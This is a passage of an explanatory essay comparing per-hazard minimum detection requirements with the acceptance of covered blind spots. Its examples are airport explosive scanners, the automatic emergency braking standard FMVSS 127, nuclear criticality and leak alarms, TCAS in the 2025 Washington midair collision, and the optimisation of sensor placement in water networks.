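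The FAA chose the list of explosives itself. For bulk charges, it reviewed what saboteurs had used in successful and attempted attacks on aircraft, finishing in 1991. For detonators, its staff visited 38 manufacturers in the United States and 20 other countries, and combined their designs with reports on what terrorists had used or might use next. The FAA also decided that the criteria needed no cost-benefit analysis, and left costs to be considered later, when it decided which scanners to deploy. The values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ and the evidence behind them are secret, so an outsider can't judge whether the minimum is demanding.

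The list also depends on what scanners can detect, not only on the threat. *Aviation Security* (2011), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which later took over certification, reviews threats to aircraft. The reviews cover the most dangerous explosives, the smallest amounts that could destroy an aircraft, and what existing or expected technology can reliably detect. If the TSA leaves an explosive off the list because no scanner can find it, every scanner can pass with the same blind spot.

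The rule for detonators is looser than the one for bulk charges. The FAA's description of the detonator table mentions a list of makes and models and an overall detection rate, but no minimum for each model. If the list had 20 models, tested equally often, a scanner could miss one model every time and still detect 95% of detonators. The Air Line Pilots Association objected to certifying these scanners at all, partly because they don't find bulk explosive. The FAA accepted scanners that missed one part of a bomb entirely, as long as they reliably found the other. It replied that scanners for bulk explosive don't find detonators either, and that neither part is likely to destroy an aircraft without the other.

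According to Martz and Crawford, the test bags don't represent real luggage because they contain nothing fragile, perishable or valuable. The tests also leave out the staff who decide whether an alarm is real, and who may clear a bag after the scanner has detected a bomb in it. Martz and Crawford add that their committee heard no evidence that scanners at airports detect as much as they did during certification.

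Airport scanners may not be set to detect everything on the current list of explosives. TSA raised its detection requirements in 2005 but didn't start deploying scanners that met them until 2009, and it raised them again in 2010. In January 2011, GAO found that some scanners were still operating at the 1998 level, in some cases because TSA had not switched on the newer software. Adding explosives to the list was also slow, partly because some were dangerous to handle and the government had trouble developing safe substitutes for tests.

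### Automatic emergency braking

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) applies the same idea to cars, with public tests. Congress ordered minimum performance standards for automatic emergency braking in 2021, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) chose the tests and issued the standard in May 2024. It covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, list the main requirements:

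- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.
- It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when it is about to hit a vehicle, and at up to 45 mph when it is about to hit a pedestrian.

In the vehicle tests, the car ahead may be stationary, moving slowly or braking. In the pedestrian tests, a dummy crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, and some of these tests take place in the dark with low and high beams. In another test, the dummy crosses from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected an error in that test in November 2024 and left the standard mostly unchanged (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

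To pass a test, the car must not touch the target. This is easy to check, but a slight touch counts as the same failure as a full-speed crash. A car that slows from 62 mph to 6 mph before contact has lost 99% of its kinetic energy and would probably hurt nobody. It fails under FMVSS 127, though a harm-weighted measure would give it nearly full credit. Carmakers object most to this part of the standard. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, calls the requirement to avoid all contact at up to 62 mph unrealistic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The group also predicts that cars built to meet the standard will brake erratically.

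NHTSA justified the standard partly by the total harm it would prevent. It estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. It put the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at between $5.82 billion and $7.26 billion. So a regulator can use expected harm to decide that a per-type rule is worth having, then enforce the rule without considering expected harm again. IIHS's finding about dark roads is a good reason to test in darkness, because a car could do well on average by braking only in daylight.

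Still, the standard has no test with a cyclist. The car must brake for vehicles at speeds between 62 and 90 mph, but no test at those speeds requires it to avoid a collision.

At the end of November 2026, the compliance date was still September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The Alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the standard. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date for major manufacturers to September 1, 2031. The change takes effect only if NHTSA adopts the proposal, although the headline of the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reads as if it were final. NHTSA is also inviting comments on technical changes, which could affect the tests.

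NHTSA cited test results as a reason for the delay. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, systems on 2025 models performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore unable to sell them. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

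These results support both sides. Without separate tests for darkness and high speed, the weakness would have been much easier to overlook, since nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But a rule that bans cars for failing the hardest test puts pressure on the regulator to postpone every test, including those that cars could already pass. If NHTSA's estimate is right, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths. The number is probably lower, because some manufacturers will improve their cars anyway and others might not have met the 2029 date. NHTSA could lower it further by enforcing the easier tests first.

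### Criticality alarms

Plants that handle enriched uranium or plutonium face a hazard called a criticality, an accidental chain reaction that releases a burst of radiation. It can start in many ways, for example when workers put too much material into one container. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the smallest accident that the alarm must detect in its alarm rule, 10 CFR 70.24, rather than listing possible causes. The rule defines this as a criticality that delivers an absorbed dose of 20 rads of neutron and gamma radiation within one minute to unshielded soft tissue 2 metres away.

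An alarm that can detect the smallest criticality accident should also detect larger ones, whatever started them, because every criticality emits the radiation that the alarm measures. The NRC therefore doesn't need to foresee each chain of mistakes that could cause one. The FAA had to foresee each explosive because no comparable signal distinguishes bombs from luggage.

The regulation doesn't explain why the threshold is 20 rads. The US industry standard for these alarms, ANSI/ANS-8.3, uses the same figure to define the "minimum accident of concern". Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of distance, so 20 rads at 2 metres corresponds to roughly 80 rads at 1 metre, 320 at half a metre and 0.8 at 10 metres. About 100 rads can cause radiation sickness. The smallest accident the alarm must detect could therefore badly injure someone handling the material, though people across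 the room would receive a small dose and have time to leave. The rule doesn't require the alarm to detect an accident three-quarters as large, which would still give about 240 rads at half a metre.

Every area must have two detectors covering it, so that one broken detector doesn't leave a blind spot. How much this helps depends on how the plant connects them. Suppose each detector works 99% of the time and they fail independently. If either can sound the alarm, the pair works 99.99% of the time. If both have to agree, which prevents many false alarms, the pair works only about 98% of the time, slightly less than one detector alone. The requirement for double coverage allows either arrangement.

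The NRC also allows exceptions. The rule doesn't require monitoring of material stored underwater or of properly packaged material in transit. Plants licensed before December 6, 1974 may keep alarms that meet an older specification. Under a related rule with the same threshold, the NRC can approve areas without alarms if the operator explains how it will prevent a criticality there. Nuclear power stations may omit the alarm if they follow the prevention rules in the NRC's *Criticality accident requirements*, such as a limit on how many fuel assemblies workers handle at once. The NRC (1997) had granted individual exemptions based on most of these conditions before it made them a general option. So the NRC relaxes even this seemingly absolute minimum where it trusts another safeguard.

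### Hazards that are not on the list

A per-type minimum protects people only from the hazard types somebody thought to test. IIHS found an example when it tested the automatic braking of three 2023 models, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, with pedestrian dummies in reflective clothing. Its standard dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to AutoInformed's *High Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*. In earlier night tests with those standard clothes, the Forester had earned the top rating, "superior", and the CR-V "advanced". IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night.

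Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* lists the four outfits that researchers used in the new tests: black, white, black with reflective strips, and black trousers with a highly reflective jacket. Top Gear Philippines reports that the cars approached the dummy at 40 km/h under different levels of street lighting. The Forester stopped in time in every run except one, according to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*. In that run, the dummy wore reflective strips in dim 10-lux lighting, and the car slowed by more than 80% before hitting it. Reflective clothing caused much more trouble for the Honda and the Mazda. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the problem a "worrisome blind spot".

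Road workers and emergency crews wear reflective clothing so that drivers will see them, but the clothing may make some cars less likely to stop for them. The Honda's good night rating didn't show this problem. FMVSS 127 wouldn't reveal it either, because the standard includes tests in darkness but not with reflective clothing. Three models are too few to show how common the problem is, but the Forester's results show that a carmaker can largely avoid it.

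If the minimum and the average come from the same tests, a hazard that nobody tests is missing from both, so untested hazards are no reason to prefer the average. An average from real crashes can include those hazards. The 27% reduction that IIHS measured covers pedestrians in every kind of clothing, so if cars often hit people in reflective jackets, the reduction is smaller. But someone still has to compare crashes by clothing to find the cause, which can happen only after people have been hurt.

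A regulator can also add a general requirement to the list. The FAA requires that detection not depend on the shape, position or orientation of the explosive, which covers far more bombs than a laboratory could build. The laboratory runs extra tests to check this, but Martz and Crawford describe the criteria for passing them as subjective. The rule then covers more hazards but loses some of the clarity that makes a pass-or-fail test attractive.

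A fixed list also affects what manufacturers build. Once a car passes, its maker gets no further credit from the regulator for recognising pedestrians that the tests leave out, and may even tune the software to the black shirts and blue trousers used in the tests. Testers could make such tuning harder by choosing clothing, lighting and walking speed at random from a wide range. But in the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles before selling them, so they need to know in advance what counts as a pass. The regulator could publish the whole range and keep secret only the conditions chosen for each test. Carmakers would then have to prepare for the whole range, but clothing outside it would still go untested.

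## The case for accepting a blind spot on conditions

Requiring a minimum detection rate for each hazard type can reject a detector for missing a hazard that something else already stops. An infrared gas sensor would fail any test that includes hydrogen, even in a plant where a catalytic sensor beside it detects the hydrogen. But the catalytic sensor can lose its sensitivity, so somebody has to keep testing it.

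On this view, the authority should judge the whole set of safeguards. A detector may keep a blind spot if its maker or operator declares it and something else covers it. The usual conditions are:

- A second detector of a different kind covers the gap, which is the idea behind advice to install two kinds of smoke alarm.
- A rule keeps the hazard out of the detector's area. A plant that has only infrared sensors in one building can ban hydrogen from that building.
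- The authority limits where or when people may use the detector. BMW's automated driving system, for example, will rarely meet a pedestrian because it works only on motorways.
- A label or manual states the gap. This helps only if the reader can do something about it.
- Somebody monitors results after approval, to find out whether the hazard is as rare and the other safeguards are as reliable as the authority assumed.

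People who want a minimum for every hazard type can accept this approach if they apply the minimum to the whole set. Let $s_i$ be the probability that the other safeguards stop an event of type $i$ that the detector has missed. The share of such events that something stops is then

$$1 - (1 - d_i)(1 - s_i)$$

If a detector catches only 10% of a hazard type, the full set of safeguards still catches 90% as long as the others stop at least 89% of what the detector misses. It is hard to know this share, $s_i$, and to keep it as high as it was on the day of approval.

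### What a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of events. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of events get past both, so together they catch 99%. If both miss the same 10%, they still catch only 90%. If they never miss the same event, they catch everything.

Most pairs fall somewhere between these cases. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two detectors' misses, the share of events that both miss is

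$$0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

A correlation of only 0.2 raises this share from 1% to 2.8%, so an engineer who assumes independence would underestimate the misses by nearly two-thirds.

Blind spots are a common cause of such correlation. Suppose 90% of events are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type. The first detector catches 99% of the common type and 10% of the rare type, or about 90% of all events. The plant can add a second detector of the same kind, or one of a different kind that catches 90% of each type. On their own, the two candidates have the same average coverage to within 0.1 percentage points. The table assumes that misses within each type are independent.

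| Detectors | Common type | Rare type | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 99% | 10% | 90.1% |
| With a second of the same kind | 99.99% | 19% | 91.9% |
| With a second of a different kind | 99.9% | 91% | 99.0% |

The second detector's value as a backup therefore depends on how well it detects the events that the first one misses, and its average is a poor measure of that. Adding a detector also increases false alarms. If each detector gives a false alarm in 1% of checks, independently of the other, and either can sound the alarm, the pair gives a false alarm in about 2% of checks.

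Accepting a blind spot also means depending heavily on the other safeguards that cover it. If the detector catches 10% of a hazard type and the other safeguards become less reliable, so that $s_i$ falls from 99% to 90%, the share of events that nothing stops rises from 0.9% to 9%. For a type that the detector catches 99% of the time, the same decline raises that share only from 0.01% to 0.1%.

### Detecting leaks in a nuclear reactor

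The water that cools a reactor core is under high pressure, and a small leak can be the first sign of a crack that will break open. US plants must have a way to detect such leaks. The original Regulatory Guide 1.45 (NRC, 1973) describes one acceptable design, which has at least three separate methods, each able to detect a leak of one gallon (3.8 litres) a minute in less than an hour.

One method measures the level and flow of water in the sumps where leaks collect. Another measures radioactive particles in the air of the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The third may measure either water that condenses on the plant's air coolers or radioactive gas in the air. Humidity, temperature and pressure may serve only as supporting signs, because they are hard to convert into a leak rate.

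The guide acknowledges a blind spot in the radioactivity monitors, which may miss very small leaks during the first few weeks of a reactor's operation because the coolant contains little radioactive material then. Sump measurements still work then because they don't depend on radioactivity. If a plant chooses to monitor radioactive gas as its third method, two of its three methods share the blind spot, whereas measuring condensed water would give it two methods that work normally in those weeks. The guide allows either choice, so three methods don't always provide three independent chances to find a leak.

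Some leaks flow from the cooling system into connected systems and never reach the sumps or the containment air. Under the guide, plants should watch for these leaks by monitoring radioactivity and water levels in the connected systems. They should also collect the expected leakage from pump seals and valves separately, so that it doesn't hide a new leak. The particle monitor should keep working through the strongest earthquake that the plant must be able to withstand and still shut down safely.

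Operators should be able to test the instruments while the reactor is running. The plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, should address which types of instrument are available, so that coverage is adequate at all times. Under the guide, plants should therefore be designed with diverse instruments and show during operation that these still work. Plants may use other methods if the NRC accepts them, and its staff review the design when a company applies for a licence.

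All three methods can miss a leak that stays below one gallon a minute. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that such a leak of coolant, which contains boric acid, had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Chokshi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2005), in *Review of Nuclear Power Reactor Coolant System Leakage Events*, report that the damage built up over a long period while the operator's programmes for inspecting the plant and correcting leaks were ineffective. Inspection was the safeguard against slow leaks, and no one had recognised that it was failing.

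The NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, dates the latest edition to May 2008. That edition's title mentions both monitoring and responding to leaks, while the 1973 title mentioned only detection.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). The fullest public account of its blind spots is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and locates them from their transponders' replies. If another aircraft comes too close, the crew first hears a warning, "Traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, TCAS issues a command such as "Climb, climb" and coordinates it with the other aircraft if that aircraft also has TCAS.

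TCAS can't detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. If a transponder replies without giving its altitude, the crew can get a warning but no command. Airspace rules require transponders that report altitude in most controlled airspace, including around busy airports. These rules should keep aircraft without such transponders away from most airliners.

The other blind spot is near the ground. TCAS gives no commands below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Below 400 feet on the way down, the spoken warning also stops, though a visual one remains. The NTSB says engineers chose these limits to prevent nuisance alerts. During design, the system reacted to aircraft waiting on the ground to take off and gave commands to crews about to land. An unnecessary command matters because crews learn to follow commands at once, even against a controller's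 instructions. A command to descend so close to the ground could also cause a crash.

Accepting TCAS's blind spot near the ground was reasonable when the FAA made the system compulsory in 1989, though someone who favours a per-type minimum could argue that it should work at every altitude. With the technology available then, that would have interrupted many landings, and crews might have learned to distrust the commands. But the blind spot left controllers, pilots' eyesight and the layout of flight paths to prevent collisions in the last few hundred feet.

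### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines flight landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. The helicopter's transponder was answering, so TCAS detected it, and the airliner's crew heard the traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision. The airliner was already too low for TCAS to give a command. Its crew had learned not to manoeuvre on a warning alone, and the warning didn't indicate where to look. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

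The helicopter's route left almost no room for error. At the maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the east bank of the Potomac would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on its way to runway 33, and the gap was smaller farther from the bank. The NTSB found that the helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, because several small errors, each within its permitted tolerance, had added up. The crew could believe they were below the limit while flying high enough to reach an airliner's path. Most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed thought the route's altitudes kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA hadn't designed the route to do that.

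Controllers normally relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and avoid them. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the airliner in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, but he was probably looking at a different aircraft. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners that evening, and he didn't tell the airliner's crew about the helicopter or give either crew a safety alert. Seventeen seconds before the collision, he told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but one of them pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked much of the message.

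The tower had its own automatic conflict alert, and the controller responded about six seconds after it sounded. The NTSB cites an estimate that between 81% and 87% of these alerts are unnecessary. The alert also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was.

Multiplying the failure rates of these safeguards would have greatly underestimated the risk. According to a model based on test flights, a pilot's chance of spotting an aircraft closing at 120 knots doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before a collision, even in daylight. If two crews each had an 85% chance and looked independently, both would miss in only about 2% of cases. But darkness and city lights made each aircraft hard for the other crew to see, and the controller's heavy workload reduced the help both crews received. The helicopter crew's night vision goggles also narrowed their field of view.

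By 2025, the original reason for switching off commands near the ground had weakened. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of the unwanted alerts can be filtered out, but nobody had lowered the limits. The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS. With its current limits, which are the same as those of TCAS, ACAS Xa would have given no command. Allowing it to give commands down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. The simulations don't measure how many ordinary landings this change would interrupt, so the NTSB wants the FAA to study that before requiring lower limits.

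### Who has to check the other safeguards

The NTSB lists the limits of the aircraft's alerting systems only as a contributing factor. Its finding of probable cause starts with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a landing path, the FAA's failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

The FAA had plenty of evidence that this reliance was risky. Its data contained 348 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of an airplane. An automated system produced 874 reports of potentially risky events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that extends past the accident. Reviewers at the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, classified none of them as a near midair collision.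 They looked mainly at whether people had followed the rules, and each reviewer judged the risk of collision subjectively.

FAA managers were also required to review every helicopter route chart once a year, but the agency couldn't produce records of these reviews for the Washington chart. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route, but senior managers didn't adopt the proposal. The FAA refused to mark danger points on the chart because it used the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground.

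The operators who relied on these safeguards knew about only part of the problem. The Army didn't monitor flight data from its helicopters and didn't know that they regularly flew above the route's altitude limit. PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner, reviewed reports from its own pilots but had no access to the FAA's data on close encounters. Helicopter operators seldom learned that their aircraft had triggered TCAS commands in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

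An authority that accepts a blind spot should therefore check the other safeguard itself or name someone who will. The checker needs data from everyone involved, and there should be a rule for what happens when the safeguard is missing or has weakened. Under the reactor guide, the plant's operating conditions should cover the availability of the instruments. Near Washington, the spacing between helicopters and airliners could shrink without any such rule taking effect.

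The checker should also be independent of the people who gain from relaxing the safeguard. Letting pilots keep their own distance from other aircraft helped the Air Traffic Organization, which also judged whether the practice was safe, move more traffic. The NTSB has asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit the organization's safety management and publish the results. It also wants a public database of close encounters, so that outsiders can see where safeguards are weakening.

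The helicopter had equipment for ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position at least once a second, but incorrect settings stopped it from broadcasting. The Army didn't find the fault when it checked the equipment after installation, and it had no regular inspections that would have found it later. The fault didn't contribute to the collision, because the airliner had no ADS-B In equipment to receive the broadcasts and the tower was tracking the helicopter by radar. The NTSB now recommends checking military transponders at least once a year.

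### Changes since the collision

When the NTSB issued its final report in January 2026, with 50 new recommendations, the FAA had already acted on the most urgent problem. It restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and removed the dangerous stretch of route from its charts about six weeks later. Improving the detectors takes much longer. Engineers completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but no aircraft had it in service when the report came out. That difference in speed is an argument for using several layers, because an authority can move a route while it waits for better equipment.

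The NTSB wants all aircraft to carry ADS-B In wherever the FAA requires ADS-B Out, with alerts that pilots can hear. In a simulation of the accident, such a system alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and indicated where to look. The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision. But they probably weren't looking at the tablets while flying low at night, and they couldn't have heard the alert because the tablets weren't connected to their helmets.

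The ROTOR Act, one of two bills Congress considered, would require wider use of ADS-B in civilian and military aircraft and close a loophole that lets some military aircraft fly without it. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025. According to Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*, the Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing cost and operational security. In February 2026, the House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds majority that the fast-track procedure required.

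The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10 in April. It would require collision-prevention technology on military aircraft by 2031. However, CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and other special mission aircraft. Victims' families objected that the technology was not ready to install, and predicted that the industry would ask for waivers and Congress would face pressure to postpone the deadline. The NTSB had criticised an earlier version but said the amended bill would address its recommendations.

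The bill would also let some operators comply with portable receivers, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. Portable equipment is cheaper to add to a small aircraft, but as the helicopter's tablets showed, it may not help a busy crew who can't hear it. The Air Line Pilots Association declined to support the bill because it didn't require a full ADS-B In system for commercial aircraft.

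In July, the NTSB urged Congress to reconcile the bills (Ryan, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, 2026). On November 17, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement to require locator systems on airliners and other civilian aircraft. The provisions for military aircraft were still under negotiation the next day (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). Cantwell demanded that military aircraft meet the same standards as everyone else in shared airspace (Associated Press story in Salina Post, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, 2026). Cruz said he believed Congress could pass the bill before the end of the year.

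## How far the choice depends on knowing which hazards will occur

A city's water network can have thousands of junctions where a contaminant could enter, and the utility can usually afford sensors at only a few of them. If the utility knows where contamination tends to happen, it can place its sensors to keep the expected number of illnesses low. Otherwise, it may prefer to limit how many people the worst contamination could sicken. Researchers have designed layouts for the same networks under both criteria, which makes it possible to measure how much worse each layout does on the criterion it wasn't designed for.

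### Four criteria for placing the same sensors

The calculation starts from a list of simulated contaminations. For each one, software tracks the contaminant through the pipes and records when it reaches each junction and how much harm it has done by then. Davis, Janke and Phillips (2013), in *Improved Methods for Sensor Placement in Water Networks*, give an example in which a contaminant passes four junctions in turn. The harm is 10 if a sensor at the first junction detects the contaminant, 50 at the second, 100 at the third, 300 at the fourth, and 800 if no sensor does. With sensors at the second and third junctions, the harm is 50, because only the earliest detection counts.

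Let $d_{sj}$ be the harm that event $s$ does if a sensor at junction $j$ detects it, and $d_{s0}$ the harm if nothing does. Under a layout $Y$, the event does harm

$$D_s(Y) = \min\left(d_{s0},\ \min_{j \in Y} d_{sj}\right)$$

A utility with $p$ sensors can then choose $Y$ in several ways:

- It can minimise the mean, $\sum_s w_s D_s(Y)$, where $w_s$ is the event's share of all events. Mathematicians call this the *p-median* problem. In its original form, a company places $p$ warehouses so that the total distance from customers to their nearest warehouse is as short as possible. Here events replace customers and harm replaces distance.
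- It can minimise the worst case, $\max_s D_s(Y)$. This is the *p-center* problem, in which the company minimises the distance for the customer who lives farthest from any warehouse.
- It can minimise *Value at Risk*, the highest harm that remains after leaving out a chosen share of the worst events, usually 5%.
- It can minimise the tail average, the mean harm over those worst 5%.

In the example, Davis and colleagues add two more events, which cause harm of 400 and 200 with the same two sensors. The mean harm across all three events is about 217, and the worst case is 400. A third sensor at the first junction would reduce the harm of the first event from 50 to 10 and the mean to about 203, but the worst case would still be 400.

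### Results for a medium-sized network

In *Formulation and Optimization of Robust Sensor Placement Problems for Contaminant Warning Systems*, Watson, Hart and Murray compared the four criteria on three real American water networks, whose names they withheld for security. Each simulated event was a 12-hour release of contaminant at one junction where people draw water. They treated all events as equally likely and counted the people sickened. They also assumed that sensors never fail and that people stop using the water as soon as a sensor detects the contaminant, so the real number of people sickened would be higher.

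The medium-sized network has about 3,000 junctions. Watson and colleagues simulated 1,621 events and placed 20 sensors. Each row of the table is a layout designed for one criterion, and the columns show the number of people sickened on each of the four measures.

| Layout minimises | Mean | Value at Risk | Tail average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 685 | 2,244 | 2,953 | 4,902 |
| Value at Risk | 740 | 2,019 | 2,699 | 5,076 |
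| Tail average | 757 | 2,112 | 2,508 | 3,962 |
| Worst case | 869 | 2,773 | 2,990 | 3,490 |

The worst-case layout reduces the number of people sickened in the worst event from 4,902 to 3,490, or by 29%. The mean rises by about the same percentage, to 882 according to the paper's text or 869 according to its table. Under the mean-optimal layout, only 14 of the 1,621 events sicken more than 3,500 people. The worst-case layout keeps all 14 below that number but makes many moderate events worse. A quarter of events sicken more than 1,445 people under the worst-case layout, compared with more than 1,011 under the mean-optimal layout.

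Much of that increase in the mean was avoidable. Several layouts have the same worst case, and minimizing only the worst case does not favor the one with the lowest mean. When Watson and colleagues searched for a low mean among layouts with a worst case of 3,490, they found one under which 768 people fall ill on average. That is 12% above the lowest possible mean, with the same 29% reduction in the worst case. This layout shares only two of its 20 sensor positions with the mean-optimal layout.

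Value at Risk was a poor safeguard against disasters. In all three networks, the layouts that minimise it have a higher worst case than the mean-optimal layouts, because it doesn't measure how much harm the worst 5% of events cause. A regulator who requires only that harm stay below some level in 95% of events likewise creates no incentive to reduce harm in the rest.

### Why good worst-case layouts are hard to find

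There are about $10^{51}$ ways to place 20 sensors at 3,000 junctions, so nobody can try them all. A common method starts with one layout and moves one sensor at a time to wherever it helps most, until no single move helps. It then repeats this from other starting layouts and keeps the best result.

On the medium-sized network, one round of this search took Watson and colleagues 0.8 seconds for the mean, 97 seconds for the worst case and 810 seconds for the tail average. On the largest network, a round took 4.4 hours for the worst case and 26 hours for the tail average. An exact solver found the best mean on the medium-sized network in about three minutes but had not found the best worst case after 24 hours. These times come from 2006 computers, but Davis and colleagues later found that the search still handles the mean better. It almost always finds the best mean, while the worst case it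 finds can be more than 10% higher than the best possible.

A still simpler method, called *greedy* placement, adds one sensor at a time and never moves any. For the mean, it always achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction in harm, provided that each extra sensor helps less as the layout grows. For the worst case, it can fail almost completely. Krause, McMahan and colleagues prove this in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* with an example of two hazards and four possible sensors. Each hazard has a specialist sensor that catches all of its events and none of the other's. The remaining two sensors are general, and each catches, say, 1% of the events of both hazards.

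Suppose the budget allows two sensors. Either specialist alone leaves the lowest detection rate at zero, while a general sensor raises it to 1%, so greedy placement chooses a general sensor first. Adding a specialist would then leave the lowest rate at 1%, while adding the other general sensor would raise it to 2%, so greedy placement chooses the general sensor again. The result is 2% detection on both hazards, although the two specialists together would detect both hazards every time. Greedy placement based on the average rate would have chosen both specialists.

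Krause and colleagues also prove that, with a fixed number of sensors, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the best worst-case result in every problem of this kind, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their own algorithm, SATURATE, therefore allows extra sensors. It works as follows:

1. Guess a score $c$ that the layout should reach on every event, where a higher score means less harm.
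2. Cap each event's score at $c$, so that exceeding $c$ on one event earns nothing.
3. Add sensors greedily to raise the mean of the capped scores, until every event reaches $c$.
4. If this takes too many sensors, try a lower $c$. Otherwise try a higher one.

In the two-hazard example, SATURATE would choose the specialists because each raises the mean capped score by 50 percentage points when $c$ is 100%.

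SATURATE is guaranteed to match the best worst-case score possible with $k$ sensors, but it may need up to $\alpha k$ sensors to do so. If scores are whole numbers and $F_i(j)$ is the score that sensor $j$ alone earns on event $i$, then

$$\alpha = 1 + \ln\left(\max_j \sum_i F_i(j)\right)$$

Krause and colleagues describe the increase in sensors as slight, but the guarantee allows a large one. If a detected event scores 1 and a missed event 0, and the best single sensor detects 1,000 events, $\alpha$ is about 7.9, so the utility might need almost eight times as many sensors. In their tests, SATURATE got no extra sensors, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the algorithm still did well.

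One of these tests used a water network with 12,527 junctions and 3,424 contaminations. When the aim was to shorten the longest detection time, greedy placement made no progress. An undetected contamination counts as lasting until the end of the simulation, so adding a sensor doesn't shorten the longest detection time until the layout detects every contamination. SATURATE avoided this problem because its capped mean improves with each extra contamination the layout detects. Greedy placement did reasonably well when the aim was to reduce the largest number of people affected.

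Sometimes the budget is too small for any method to improve the worst case. *Comparison of topological, empirical and optimization-based approaches for locating quality detection points* examined where a municipality samples its water. The existing points detected 18% of simulated contaminations, and an optimised set detected 29%. Worst-case detection is zero for both sets, so they would score the same on a worst-case test.

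Davis and colleagues found a faster exact method for networks where the worst case can improve. They set a limit on harm and, for each event, rule out every junction where detection would come too late to meet it. They then look for the smallest set of junctions that includes at least one remaining junction for every event. If the budget covers that set, they try a lower limit, and otherwise a higher one. In effect, they find the lowest limit on harm that the utility can meet for every event within its budget.

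A utility can also set a limit on the worst case and minimise the mean among the layouts that meet it. Davis and colleagues report that if the limit is within 5% of the best possible worst case, the mean can generally be close to its lowest possible value. Favouring one criterion may therefore sacrifice less on the other than a comparison of the two extreme layouts suggests.

### When an attacker chooses the place

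If every contamination is an accident at a random junction, the utility should choose the mean-optimal layout. On the medium-sized network, an average of 197 more people per event would fall ill under the first worst-case layout, and 83 more under the better version. The calculation changes if an attacker chooses the junction because, as Watson and colleagues point out, the most harmful events are rare among all possible events but no harder to carry out than the others. Keeping details of the network secret helps, though insiders might know its weak points and a trained engineer might be able to infer them.

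Watson and colleagues don't calculate how common such attacks must be to justify a worst-case layout, but their figures make it possible. Let $e$ be the share of contaminations that come from an attacker who finds the worst point for the layout in use, and suppose the rest occur at random junctions. With the means and worst cases from their text, the expected number of people sickened per event is

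$$685(1-e) + 4{,}902e \quad \text{with the mean-optimal layout}$$

$$882(1-e) + 3{,}490e \quad \text{with the worst-case layout}$$

The two are equal when $197(1-e) = 1{,}412e$, which gives a break-even share of $e = 197/1{,}609$, or about 12%. The worst-case layout is better above that share. The next table shows the same calculation for all three networks. For the medium-sized network, it uses the slightly different mean from the paper's table.

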